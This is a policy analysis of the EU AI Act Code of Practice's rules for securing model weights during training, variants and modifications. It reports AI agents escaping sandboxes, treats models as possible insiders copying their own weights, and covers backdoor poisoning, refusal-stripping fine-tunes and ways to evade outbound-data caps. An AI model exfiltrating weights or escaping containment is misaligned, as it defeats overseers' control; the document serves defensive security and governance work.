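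While a model is running or training, its weights have to be readable somewhere. Confidential computing protects them by keeping them in a part of the processor's memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The key service releases the decryption key only after checking a signed statement from the hardware about which software is running. This would stop an intruder who had gained full control of the operating system, or a dishonest employee of the cloud company. But a large run needs this protection on every chip and on the connections between them, and the protection makes faults harder to trace. The Code requires it only "as appropriate", and it may not yet be feasible for a complete training process. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), an archive of the company's past safety goals, lists an analysis of whether the company could use confidential computing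 throughout model development as a candidate research project in February 2026. It was not one of the two projects that Anthropic had under way in April.

The last control in Appendix 4.2 limits entry to data centres and other sensitive workplaces to people who need to be there, with regular inspections for unauthorised people and devices. It prevents someone from removing a drive or attaching a device to the network. Many people need access during a large training run. Technicians replace failed parts every day, and many companies rent the building or train in one hall while builders finish the next.

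### People and software with access

Appendix 4.3 covers the software through which people and programs access the weights in use. The company has to authorise each person and program explicitly, require a second proof of identity besides a password, and review these authorisations at least every six months. The reviews stop staff from accumulating access rights as they change teams. But a whole 100-day training run can fall between two reviews, so someone who left the project in its first week could keep access until the model was finished.

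A six-monthly review could easily have missed an incident at Anthropic in which a route to its models stayed open for several weeks. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April 2026 led the company to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential for using models through software. They reached models including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took any weights.

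Companies must also have a security team examine every interface with access to the weights for flaws, or run automated reviews at least as strict as those for their other sensitive code. Engineers change training code daily, so in practice most of this work will be automated. The Code also requires companies to limit how many people have direct access that bypasses the hardened interfaces. This limit is hard to keep to when a training run crashes on a weekend and every idle hour is expensive. Requiring a second person to approve direct access is a reasonable compromise, since an engineer can still get in quickly.

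### A cap on outbound data

The remaining item in Appendix 4.3 is to reduce the risk of exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of weights, with methods such as limits on output. Such limits can help because weights are very large files, while most of what legitimately leaves a secure cluster is small.

Suppose a model's weights take up 1 TB and the company allows no more than 10 GB a day to leave the cluster. A thief would need at least 100 days to get all of them out. Without the cap, copying them over a 10-gigabit connection would take about 13 minutes. For the trillion-weight model above, the bare weights would take 200 days and the full checkpoint 1,400 days, or nearly four years. The delay gives the company time to notice the theft, and a checkpoint from the middle of the run would be out of date before the thief finished copying it.

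A thief would compress the file first. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the file from 2 TB to 0.5 TB and the transfer time from 200 days to 50, with a modest loss of quality. Using four network exits with separate caps would cut the time further, to less than two weeks, so the cap has to apply to the total data leaving through all exits.

The cap also obstructs legitimate traffic. Sending one full checkpoint to a second data centre would use up almost four years' allowance, so the company has to exempt that connection and secure the second site as strictly as the first. A popular chatbot's answers also exceed the cap, since 500 million a day at 2 kilobytes each add up to 1 TB. The company can send answers by a separate text-only route with its own limits for each user, but it then has to watch for weights disguised as text.

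Anthropic adopted limits on outbound bandwidth in 2025. The controls listed in its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) also include two-person approval for access to weights and restrictions on the software that staff computers can run.

### Staff, models and tampered data

To address insider threats, Appendix 4.4 requires background checks on employees and contractors who have or might reasonably obtain access to unreleased weights, and on those with access to the systems that manage that access. The checks are meant to keep spies from being hired. They extend beyond the research team because whoever runs the key-management service can reach the weights indirectly. For staff in the EU, data protection law restricts what an employer may do with information on criminal convictions. A check at hiring is also little help in detecting someone whom a foreign intelligence service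 approaches three years later. The Code adds training in how to recognise and report insider threats.

Unusually, the Code treats the model itself as a possible insider that might copy its own weights elsewhere or sabotage the company's work. The defence it lists is a sandbox, an isolated environment such as a virtual machine, where the model can run commands without reaching the rest of the network. In reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks in thousands of these sandboxes at once. Each one has to stop the model's commands from reaching the weights, which are kept on other machines.

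Developers often can't seal a sandbox completely because many useful tasks need software from outside it, and each service that the model can reach is a possible way out. OpenAI's agents escaped through the store of software packages that the company had provided for them. Contractors add to the risk. In the incidents that Anthropic reported in July 2026, its models reached the internet because someone had misconfigured a third party's test environment, according to the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, so containment depended mostly on the sandbox.

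Companies must also check training data for signs of tampering, because someone could plant examples that make the finished model misbehave when its input contains a secret phrase. The check is very hard to do well. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to make models produce gibberish in response to such a phrase, and that the number hardly changed with the size of the model. A large training run uses trillions of tokens, so the company is looking for a few hundred documents among billions. If it finds some halfway through the run, it will want to go back to a checkpoint from before the model was trained on them, which is a good reason to keep some old checkpoints and make sure that nobody can alter them.

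### Staging the controls

Measure 6.2 of the Code allows signatories to introduce security controls in stages, "in line with the increase in model capabilities".

There is a good case for protecting early checkpoints less strictly. When pre-training starts, the weights are random numbers, and for some time afterwards the model is worse than many that anyone can download. Strict controls cost money and slow researchers down, and under the Code, mitigation should be proportionate to risk. Anthropic's policy follows the same idea and requires stronger protection against theft once a model reaches certain capability thresholds. It also requires this protection if the company has not yet established that a model is well below the threshold.

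Early copies are a danger because they stay where they were. A registry that starts on day 50 will not include a copy that someone took to a test server on day 30. That copy may have little value by itself, but its value can rise if a company or a thief can use cheap post-training to make an old base model much more capable. A file that deserved light protection when the company saved it may therefore deserve more a year later. Companies should reassess stored checkpoints when post-training methods improve, not just when they train a larger model.

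Intruders are a bigger worry than stray files, because someone who enters the network while security is loose can wait there for better weights. Some controls are also difficult to add later. Confidential computing, for example, needs suitable hardware and software, and companies are reluctant to rebuild the system while thousands of chips are running. Capability is also hard to measure as it grows. During training, the Code requires only lighter evaluations, at trigger points the company chooses, so the model may pass a capability threshold some time before anyone knows.

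The Code limits how far a company can rely on staging. Its Security Goal has to take expected capabilities into account, and Measure 4.2 allows it to proceed with development only if the risks are acceptable. If it can foresee that they will soon stop being acceptable, it must act before it proceeds. The controls should therefore arrive ahead of the capabilities that call for them. For the 100-day run in the earlier example, which passes 10^25 operations on day 25, a sensible schedule might be:

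- from day 1, the registry, encryption, managed devices and background checks, which are fairly cheap at the start and painful to add later
- before day 25, approval by two people for direct access and a cap on outbound data
- before post-training, strict sandboxes, and confidential computing wherever it is practical

Before launch, the AI Office can see little of how a signatory protects its checkpoints. The signatory must have its general framework in place within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, but it discloses its Security Goal and the controls it actually uses in the Model Report, around launch, after the months when the checkpoints were most exposed.

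### What Anthropic does during training

Anthropic publishes dated security goals, which give some idea of a leading company's progress. It made several changes after the incidents in summer 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the company had cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Live-System Tests*, also reports hardened sandboxes, real-time monitoring and stricter controls on training. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing across the industry.

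In the October version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to make most of a list of security improvements by July 2027 to harden its systems against attempts to compromise its weights or training. It added the physical security of data centres to this goal because it is building more of its own data centres. By January 2027, it wants central records of all critical development work, with AI searching them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. The public version leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers. Anthropic says it hopes to remain well protected against most attackers who try to steal weights, but cannot promise a particular level of effectiveness.

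Anthropic thinks its AI systems could plausibly automate the work of large, first-rate research teams as soon as early 2027. It expects to have met most of its goals by then, but the deadline for broad security hardening of its systems is several months later.

The company has also tried more extreme measures. In May it doubted that isolated networks, which have no ordinary connection to the outside, would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes to measure how much they would slow its work, and it planned to soon move some of the systems that run models into isolated environments. Little of this effort had gone into physical security. Separately, the company built a tool that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights, which would help detect an attacker who had altered a model after training.

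Anthropic voluntarily delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026). The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives the main reasons as improving the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developer intends. No incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but the passage concerns the start of training. Anthropic paused releases as a separate measure, and it had also limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it strengthened its controls.

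A delay at this point avoids the main problem with staging, because the company can improve its security before there are any weights to steal. It also came just before the point when, on the Commission's reading, the EU duty begins. Anthropic has signed the Code, so Measure 4.2 would have required it to fix its security before going ahead if it had judged that weak security made the new model's risks unacceptable. Amodei presented the delay as the company's own choice and said that it could last longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", which Anthropic will judge for itself.

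## Fine-tuned and other variants of a model

A company that has trained a large model usually keeps more than one set of weights. It makes versions for chat, programming and cheaper hardware, and a few that only its own testers use. Once other companies have a copy, they make versions too. Someone could steal any of these files, so it matters whose model each version is and who has to protect it.

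### Versions the provider makes

Providers make variants in several ways:

- Fine-tuning trains the model further on a narrower set of examples, such as legal documents.
- Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware.
- Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate the outputs of a larger one.
- Merging combines the weights of several versions, often by simple averaging, to get some of the strengths of each.
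- For a safeguard-free version, the company trains the model to help with any request, or leaves out the training in refusals. It keeps this version for testing. The Code's term is "helpful-only".

Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, a provider's fine-tuned and other variants are all the same model if they come from one large pre-training run. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final Guidelines, the compute threshold for a new model applies only to companies other than the original provider. A provider that uses more compute for post-training than it used for pre-training still has the same model, even if it sells the result under a different name.

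This rule is hard to apply to distillation. Some student models start as a cut-down copy of the teacher, so they are a later stage of the teacher's development. Others start from random weights and go through their own large pre-training run, the point at which the Commission says a lifecycle begins. The annex to the Guidelines seems to allow for both cases, since it mentions parent models that coincide with the student and parent models that don't.

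Whether the student counts as a separate model or as a version of the teacher can decide whether it needs any protection. Suppose the teacher took 6×10^25 FLOP to train and the student took 8×10^24, including the compute the teacher used to write unpublished training examples for it. The European Commission lets the student's provider leave out the compute used to train the teacher. If the student is a separate model, it is therefore below the 10^25 threshold and its provider has no Article 55 duty for it unless the Commission designates it, but if it is a version of the teacher, it is covered from the start.

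Merging can have the opposite effect. Suppose a company trains a base model with 6×10^24 FLOP and fine-tunes two versions, one for mathematics and one for programming, with 3×10^24 each. Each version alone totals 9×10^24. If the company averages their weights, all the training behind both counts, and the total of 1.2×10^25 puts the merged model over the threshold, although averaging takes almost no computing. Since the Commission treats all these versions as one model, the company then has to secure the older ones as well.

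### What "model" means in the Code

The versions don't all need the same protection, even if they are all one model. The Code's glossary, in the copy published by the Future of Life Institute, defines "model" in the context of systemic risk as all the versions that together make up the risk. It lists the most advanced versions, the corresponding versions with few or no safeguards, and widely used versions.

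A signatory therefore can't leave a version out of its security planning just because no customer will see it. It can argue for lighter protection of a version that adds nothing to the risk, such as a small distilled model for phones. The Commission's reading still treats that version as part of the model, so it needs "adequate" protection, but that may require little for such a file.

In the Code's comparisons between models, "model" means a single version. A company must therefore compare version by version when it relies on the exemption for models weaker than one that anyone can download.

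The AI Office should learn about test versions from the Model Report, which has to describe the versions that a company sells or uses, including how their safeguards and risks differ. Under the Code, a version counts as used even if only the company itself uses it.

### Why a safeguard-free version can need more protection

If a model refuses to answer questions about biological weapons, a test shows that the refusals work but not what it could answer without them. The company needs to know this because someone may later remove the refusals. The Code requires evaluators to try at least as hard as a realistic attacker would to draw out the model's capabilities. Where appropriate, they get the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version "if it exists", but companies don't have to make one.

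A version of the model without safeguards often needs only a little more protection against weight theft than the product does. A thief who steals the product's weights can cheaply remove its refusals, so stealing the version without safeguards saves only some time and skilled work.

Someone can also misuse the safeguard-free version through its interface, without taking any weights. A stolen login for that version lets them avoid the refusals, filters and staff watching for abuse that they would face with a stolen login for the product. The contractors who obtained an API key for Anthropic's models took no weights either. Encrypting the files, which is central to the Code's controls for unreleased weights, does not prevent this kind of misuse. The company needs to keep the list of users short, give each user a separate login that soon expires, and run the safeguard-free version where ordinary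 staff accounts cannot reach it.

Theft of fine-tuned variants becomes a bigger concern when a company makes a model safer by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats from the pre-training data of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models then resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on those kinds of texts. Someone who stole one of these models would not get the dangerous knowledge. But a careful company will want to test what happens if someone trains the knowledge back in, and to do that it has to make that variant itself. While the variant exists, it may be the most dangerous model the company has.

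Some of these versions are also very small files, because engineers often train an adapter instead of changing all the weights. For a square block of d × d weights, an adapter consists of two thin blocks, d × r and r × d, whose product the software adds to the original. It has 2dr numbers instead of d², which is 0.2% as many when d = 16,384 and r = 16. For the trillion-weight model in the earlier example, whose weights take up 2 TB, an adapter that removed the refusals would take up about 4 GB, so a cap of 10 GB a day on outbound data wouldn't stop someone from copying it out. The adapter is useless by itself, but anyone who also has the ordinary weights, perhaps from a customer's server, can combine the two. Companies should therefore track adapters as carefully as full copies.

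### Access for outside evaluators

Under the Code, outside evaluators may need access to versions without safeguards both before and after launch. Before launch, Appendix 3.5 requires independent evaluators to test the model with the same kind of access as in-house teams. This can include activations (the numbers that pass between a model's layers) and gradients (which measure how a small change in each weight would alter the output). Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. After launch, Measure 3.5 requires the company to give an adequate number of evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

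Neither requirement applies if the model is no riskier than a suitable reference model, usually one that the company has already assessed. A company can also launch without outside tests if it has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator, but it must account for the added uncertainty. After launch, a company can give fewer evaluators access to the version without safeguards than to the product, and set stricter security for that version.

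Measure 3.5 allows access through an interface, on-premise access "(including transport)", hardware that the company supplies, or public download of the weights. On-premise access could mean taking a copy of the model to the evaluator, but because access has to be free, it could also mean bringing evaluators to the company's offices and paying for the trip. It is much easier to protect the model during a visit. Public download makes sense only for a version that the company is willing to let everyone have, so it hardly suits one without safeguards.

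An interface lets evaluators study a model while its weights stay on the company's servers. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argue in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* that evaluators need to look inside a model to find hidden risks, and they discuss safeguards for doing this remotely. In one arrangement, evaluators send their analysis code to the company's servers and get only the results back. The company has to check those results, because raw internal data can reveal information about the weights.

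If a copy of the weights leaves the company, the company still has to secure it, because Commitment 6 has no exception for weights held elsewhere. The registry also has to cover every location. By default, an evaluator's server is an unmanaged device, which is supposed to trigger an alert. The company can solve this by lending the evaluator a sealed machine that the company administers. The weights on it are encrypted, and the company's key service releases the key only to approved software and only until the test ends. After the 20 days, nobody at the evaluator can read the file left on the machine. If the company sends the weights on a disk instead, it has to trust the evaluator to delete them.

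The Code requires evaluators to have information-security protocols. Its rule on background checks for contractors who might reach unreleased weights still applies when outsiders are given access, so the evaluator's staff need checking too. The AI Office is also working on a way to score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the provider, including from the provider's managerial and financial influence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (2026) describes a workshop in July at which experts from 19 organisations discussed the proposal.

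Independence and security conflict here. A provider that vets the evaluators' staff and runs their machines has some power over the evaluators. The Code also forbids the provider to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' express permission. But for a version without safeguards, those records are the best way to notice that someone else is using an evaluator's login. Evaluators should probably agree to a limited security log that the provider's model developers cannot read.

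If the evaluator loses the copy, the provider is still responsible under the Act. The evaluator has no duty under Article 55 because it has not placed any model on the market. It can owe the provider damages under their contract, but the contract doesn't transfer the provider's duty to it.

### Copies on a customer's servers

A provider that installs a model on a customer's machines still has the cybersecurity duty, even though it no longer physically controls the weights. Google, for example, has offered Gemini since 2025 on machines in customers' data centres, including machines with no internet connection.

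The security measures for a customer's copy are much the same as for an evaluator's: sealed machines, encrypted weights, an entry in the registry and a contract that allows inspections and requires deletion at the end. But a customer keeps its copy for years, while an evaluator keeps one for weeks. An installation with no outside connection is harder for outsiders to attack, but the provider's key service can't reach it, so the keys have to be on site and the provider may not learn of a theft until its next inspection.

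Each additional copy also raises the risk that at least one will be lost. If 50 customers each had an independent 1% chance of losing their copy in a given year, the chance of at least one loss would be about 40%. A provider with a demanding Security Goal may have to limit how many copies it hands out, or install a less capable version. It has little reason to give any customer a version without safeguards.

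### When another company changes the model

A downstream modifier is a company that changes a model without being its provider or acting for the provider. Under the Guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

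| Original model | The modifier becomes a provider above |
|---|---|
| Trained with 6×10^25 FLOP | 2×10^25 FLOP |
| Systemic-risk model, figure unknown | about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25 |
| Other general-purpose model, figure unknown | about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23 |

The last two rows apply only if the modifier can't be expected to know the original figure and can't estimate it either. For an open model, it often can. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 300 billion weights and 33 trillion training tokens took about 6×10^25 operations. The estimate is worth making because a company that adds 5×10^24 operations to this model is far below the line of 2×10^25, but would be above the fallback if it could neither know nor estimate the original figure.

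The threshold was much lower in the draft guidelines of spring 2025. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines* reports that, under that draft, anyone who used more than around 3×10^21 FLOP to modify a general-purpose model would have become the provider of one. This threshold did not scale with the original model.

If a modification to a systemic-risk model exceeds the threshold, the modified model is also a systemic-risk model, and the modifier must notify the Commission and comply with Article 55, including the security duty. These duties apply only if the modifier also meets the ordinary definition of a provider, so a company that modifies a model but never places the result on the market could make the same arguments about in-house use as the original developer.

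The Commission does not explain how to count successive modifications. Suppose one company adds 1.5×10^25 FLOP to the model above and a second company adds another 1.5×10^25 to the result. Together they have added half as much training compute as the original model used, but neither has crossed the threshold of 2×10^25.

### Whether security can stop at the modification

Recital 109 says that a modifier's obligations should be limited to the modification. For paperwork, this means the modifier documents what it changed and which data it used, and leaves the rest to the original provider. The Guidelines apply the limit to documentation, the copyright policy and the summary of training data, but do not mention it when they discuss Article 55.

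Weights are harder to divide because full fine-tuning changes nearly every number in the file. The modified file contains W + Δ, where W is the original weights and Δ is the change. If the original is public, anyone who gets the modified file can subtract W to recover Δ. The modifier must therefore protect the whole file to protect its change, so the recital's limit makes no practical difference to the modifier's security.

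When the original model is closed and the modifier works on a licensed copy, the modifier's file also contains most of what the original provider has to protect. Both companies then have a duty to protect the same file. The limit could work as written only if the modifier stores its changes separately as an adapter. The modifier would then secure the adapter, and the original provider would secure the base model. But both have to be in memory together whenever the modified model runs, and someone has to protect the machine that holds them.

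For security, Recital 109 is better read as limiting a modifier's duty to its own copy of the model, which it has to secure in full. It need not fix weaknesses in the original provider's data centre. The European Commission's FAQ on the Guidelines describes a modifier's obligations as limited to documenting the modification, but this is a weak argument for a narrower security duty. The FAQ contrasts documenting the modification with documenting the entire model, so the limit is about how much a modifier has to write down.

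### Three cases below the line

Suppose first that a customer fine-tunes a model by uploading examples through an interface. The provider trains the model on its own servers, and the customer can use the result but never gets the weights. The Commission says in a footnote that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. The provider has that control here, so the new version is most naturally the provider's, and the provider has to secure it however much computing the customer paid for. The customer only has to protect its login and data.

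The provider may have thousands of versions of a model, some without working safeguards. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's interface, for less than $0.20, was enough to make it comply with harmful requests. A provider that doesn't test its customers' versions could be hosting some that lack safeguards without knowing it.

In the second case, the customer has a licensed private copy of a closed model and fine-tunes it on its own servers with 10^23 FLOP. This is below even the fallback threshold, so the customer does not become a provider. It makes more sense to treat the modified copy as still the original provider's model than as nobody's, because no new provider has taken over, the file contains nearly everything that was worth stealing before, and the original provider can still control it through the licence. One could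 argue otherwise, because the Commission's rule that all versions are one model covers only work by the provider or on its behalf. A prudent provider will write its security terms to cover modified weights too.

In the third and most troublesome case, a company downloads an open model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP, adds 10^25 FLOP of its own reinforcement learning, keeps the new weights secret and sells access to the modified model. The company has used a sixth of the original training compute, which is half the amount that would make it a provider. The original developer has no contract with the company beyond a public licence, does not hold the new weights and may not know that they exist. Even if the developer still has a duty to secure the original weights after publishing them, it can't protect a file on someone else's servers. So it seems that nobody has a duty under Article 55 to secure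 the new weights.

If the extra training was only a light adaptation, such as teaching the model a company's product catalogue, the new weights don't need much protection, because a thief could download the original for free. That reasoning no longer holds if the training made the model much better at finding software flaws.

A better answer is that the test is whether the change is significant, and the one-third threshold is only an indicator of that. A change that makes the weights much more dangerous to lose is presumably significant, so on this view the company is a provider. It could object that the Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and equates these with the one-third threshold. A court would not have to follow either document. Under Article 3(3), anyone who develops a general-purpose model and places it on the market under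 their own name is a provider, and according to recital 97, fine-tuning can produce a new model.

However, I don't expect the AI Office to bring such a case soon, because the Commission bases its enforcement on the Guidelines and the company has stayed below their threshold. For now, the company protects these weights mostly because it wants to keep them from competitors.

### Whether one third is the right line

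A little training can change a model a great deal. In *s1*, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 problems with worked reasoning. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 27% to 50%, and to 57% when the researchers also extended its reasoning. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips and used at most about 2.5×10^19 FLOP. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5×10^24 FLOP to pre-train the model, so the one-third line was about 47,000 times the fine-tuning compute. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, which took a small fraction of the chip time used for pre-training, would also have been far below the line if another company had done it.

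These gains came from models whose developers had not yet trained them much in long reasoning. Leading developers now do this training themselves, so a modifier can gain less with little compute. When OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss before release in 2025, its researchers fine-tuned it to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI already sold. So fine-tuning with little compute doesn't always produce a large jump in capability, but a compute test can't identify the cases where it does.

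Because of the line, similar companies can also have different duties. A company that trains a model from scratch with 1.1×10^25 FLOP has the full security duty, while one that adds the same amount to an open model trained with 6×10^25 FLOP is below the line, although its model will probably be more capable. The more compute the original model was trained with, the more a modifier can add without becoming a provider.

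The Commission concedes that computing is an imperfect proxy for capability, but chose it because companies can estimate it fairly easily, whereas they could dispute at length whether a change in test scores is significant. It set the threshold relative to the computing used to train the original model so that models of all sizes are treated equally. The same fine-tuning data takes ten times as much computing on a model with ten times as many weights, so a modifier would reach a fixed threshold with less data on a larger model. For ordinary training, a modifier reaches the one-third threshold by using a third as much data as the original developer. The Commission also reasons that the original provider can't foresee the risks of such a large modification.

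That last reason is a good one for removed refusals. Removing refusals changes the systemic risk and costs almost nothing, but everyone knows that people will do it, so the original provider can plan for it. The Code also requires that provider's safeguards to be robust enough against fine-tuning attacks, given how the provider releases the model. Making every hobbyist who removes refusals a provider under Article 55 would achieve little.

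The reason is less convincing for a company that adds new abilities and keeps the weights to itself. The original provider can't foresee what a competitor will do with 10^25 FLOP and private data, even though that amount of compute is below the one-third threshold. When the Commission set the threshold in 2025, it expected few modifications to exceed it, and said it might change its approach as companies used more compute to modify models. Reinforcement learning could cause that increase. A modifier that used it as heavily on an open model as xAI did on Grok 4 would be well over the threshold.

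## The exemption for models weaker than a downloadable one

Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a systemic-risk model whose capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" with weights that anyone can download. The exemption covers the whole commitment, including the Security Goal and every control in Appendix 4, so the company has no duty under the Code to protect that model. Several companies now publish the weights of models that are nearly as capable as the best closed ones, so many commercial models could qualify within months of launch.

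The Code's glossary narrows the exemption slightly by defining "model" as a systemic-risk model, so the downloadable model must also be one. Comparisons are between single versions, so a company also can't cite one open model that is good at biology and another that is good at programming and argue that together they outperform its own.

Under the single-version rule, an early checkpoint also counts as a version. Early checkpoints are less capable than any leading open model, so read literally, the exemption covers much of a training run. The Security Goal has to allow for the capabilities a company expects, but an exempt version needs no Security Goal. A company that relied on the exemption would start securing its weights only when they overtook the open ones. By then, earlier copies of the weights would already exist, and any intruders would already be in its systems.

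### How the exemption entered the Code

The exemption was added late in the drafting. In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2025) proposed a security commitment with no exception for weaker models. The commitment set a minimum of level 3 on RAND's scale and also covered "associated assets", meaning any information critical to training, such as algorithmic insights, training data and code.

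The final text, which the European Commission published that July, contains the exemption. It replaces the fixed minimum with a Security Goal that each company writes for itself, and its commitment no longer mentions associated assets. The chairs did not explain the exemption in their statement on the final text, but the exemption fits a principle in the third draft, that a measure should not impose a burden out of proportion to its aim. If hundreds of models cross the compute threshold, as the chairs feared, most will be weaker than the best open model, and the exemption will spare their providers the most expensive part of the Code.

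### What a thief gains from a weaker model

The case for the exemption is that stealing a weaker model adds little to what anyone can already download. A criminal who wants help with hacking can download the stronger open model for free and run it without being monitored. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of two recent open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, the testers only had to try again a few times. Open models are also cheap to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's model.

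This argument is good for a general chatbot that is weaker than an open model at everything. But it assumes that only the model's current capabilities are worth protecting and that theft is the only danger.

Weights can contain private data. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could extract hundreds of passages of training text word for word from GPT-2, including people's names and phone numbers. If a company has trained a mediocre model on customers' emails, the existence of a better open model does not protect those customers. EU data protection law still requires the company to secure personal data even when the exemption applies, but the AI Act has no equivalent requirement for business secrets in the weights.

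Anyone who has a model's weights can also learn about how the company builds its models. They can see the number and shape of the layers and study the effects of unpublished training methods. Attackers can also practise on a stolen model. Zou and colleagues found in 2023 that nonsensical-looking strings, optimised to defeat refusals on open models, often worked on closed models too. An older model from the same company is probably a better practice target than another company's model, because the company is likely to have trained its current product in a similar way.

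Further training can also make the comparison out of date. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, and differs mainly in its post-training. Someone who stole a closed model with a strong base and dated post-training could try to improve it in the same way. If the developer did so and the model overtook the open one, the exemption would end, but the developer could not recall copies stolen while it applied.

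The case for the exemption is weakest on tampering. Someone who secretly alters a model can make it leak users' data or write faulty code, and a better model on a download site does not protect the people using the altered one. There may be many of them, since companies often use cheaper, weaker models for routine work. Yet the exemption removes Appendix 4.4's measures against sabotage as well as those against theft. Since it rests on the argument about thieves, it should have removed only the measures against theft.

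The exemption can matter less in practice because companies rarely secure each model separately. If a weaker model shares its storage and access controls with a stronger one, the company still has to protect those shared systems because of the stronger model. The exemption matters most to a company whose only systemic-risk model was weaker than the downloadable ones from the start.

### What "inferior" means

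The Code does not define "inferior". It names no tests, sets no margin of error and does not specify who makes the comparison. That would be harmless if models were better or worse at everything at once, but their abilities are uneven. Suppose a closed model and the best open one have these invented scores out of 100:

| Measure | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 78 | 84 |
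| Mathematics | 81 | 86 |
| Programming | 70 | 75 |
| Biology | 62 | 66 |
| Cyber offence | 74 | 58 |
| Average | 73.0 | 73.8 |

If the exemption compares models overall, the closed model is inferior because it trails on four of the five measures and on the average. Its provider could then drop Commitment 6, leaving a model that is far better at hacking than the open one with no protection under the Code. The result also depends on how the average is weighted. If cyber offence counts double, the closed model scores 73.2 and the open one 71.2, so the exemption no longer applies.

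On an every-risk reading, the closed model is exempt only if the same open model beats it in each ability that matters for systemic risk. The Code specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The closed model fails this test because it is better at cyber offence, regardless of how it performs in mathematics. A variant fine-tuned on private virology data would also need protection if it led in virology, even if it were worse than an open model at nearly everything else.

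Real models raise the same problem. The testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 55 points on a general index, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each scored 53. Under the overall reading, with that index as the measure, OpenAI could have stopped applying Commitment 6 to Astra on 4 November, when Moonshot released Kimi's weights. Yet in October Astra had shared first place on a cybersecurity index from the research group Epoch AI, with 171 points. The best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 160, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

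Moonshot had deliberately made its model worse at hacking. By Maier's account, it removed security-related data from two stages of training before the open release. A version trained with that data solved 90.5% of a set of exploit-writing tasks, and the released version solved 81.0%. The precaution was sensible, but it makes an overall comparison more misleading, because an open model close to the leaders in general ability may be further behind in the skill its developer held back.

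Choosing an index is difficult even on the overall reading. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different Artificial Analysis index, designed for comparisons over time. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro had only reached a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had already attained. Fable 5.1 is therefore inferior to Kimi on one Artificial Analysis index but not on the other.

A company could defend the overall reading by pointing to Appendix 2.2 of the Code, which lets a signatory skip some tests if its model is no riskier than a reference model. For each risk, the model must score no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible or immaterial differences, on tests of both general and risk-specific capabilities. The signatory must also expect no materially different way for harm to occur, and must leave a wide safety margin if it knows little about the reference model.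 The drafters evidently knew how to require a risk-by-risk comparison, but they did not write one into Commitment 6.

The every-risk reading is still the better one. The stated purpose of Commitment 6 is to keep the risks from theft and unauthorised access acceptable, and under a recital, signatories should interpret every commitment in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Comparing models by their average capability defeats that aim when it exempts a model that is much better at hacking than the downloadable one. The argument for the exemption also works only risk by risk, since an open model's strength in algebra doesn't help a thief who wants a hacking tool.

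### How long a leading model stays protected

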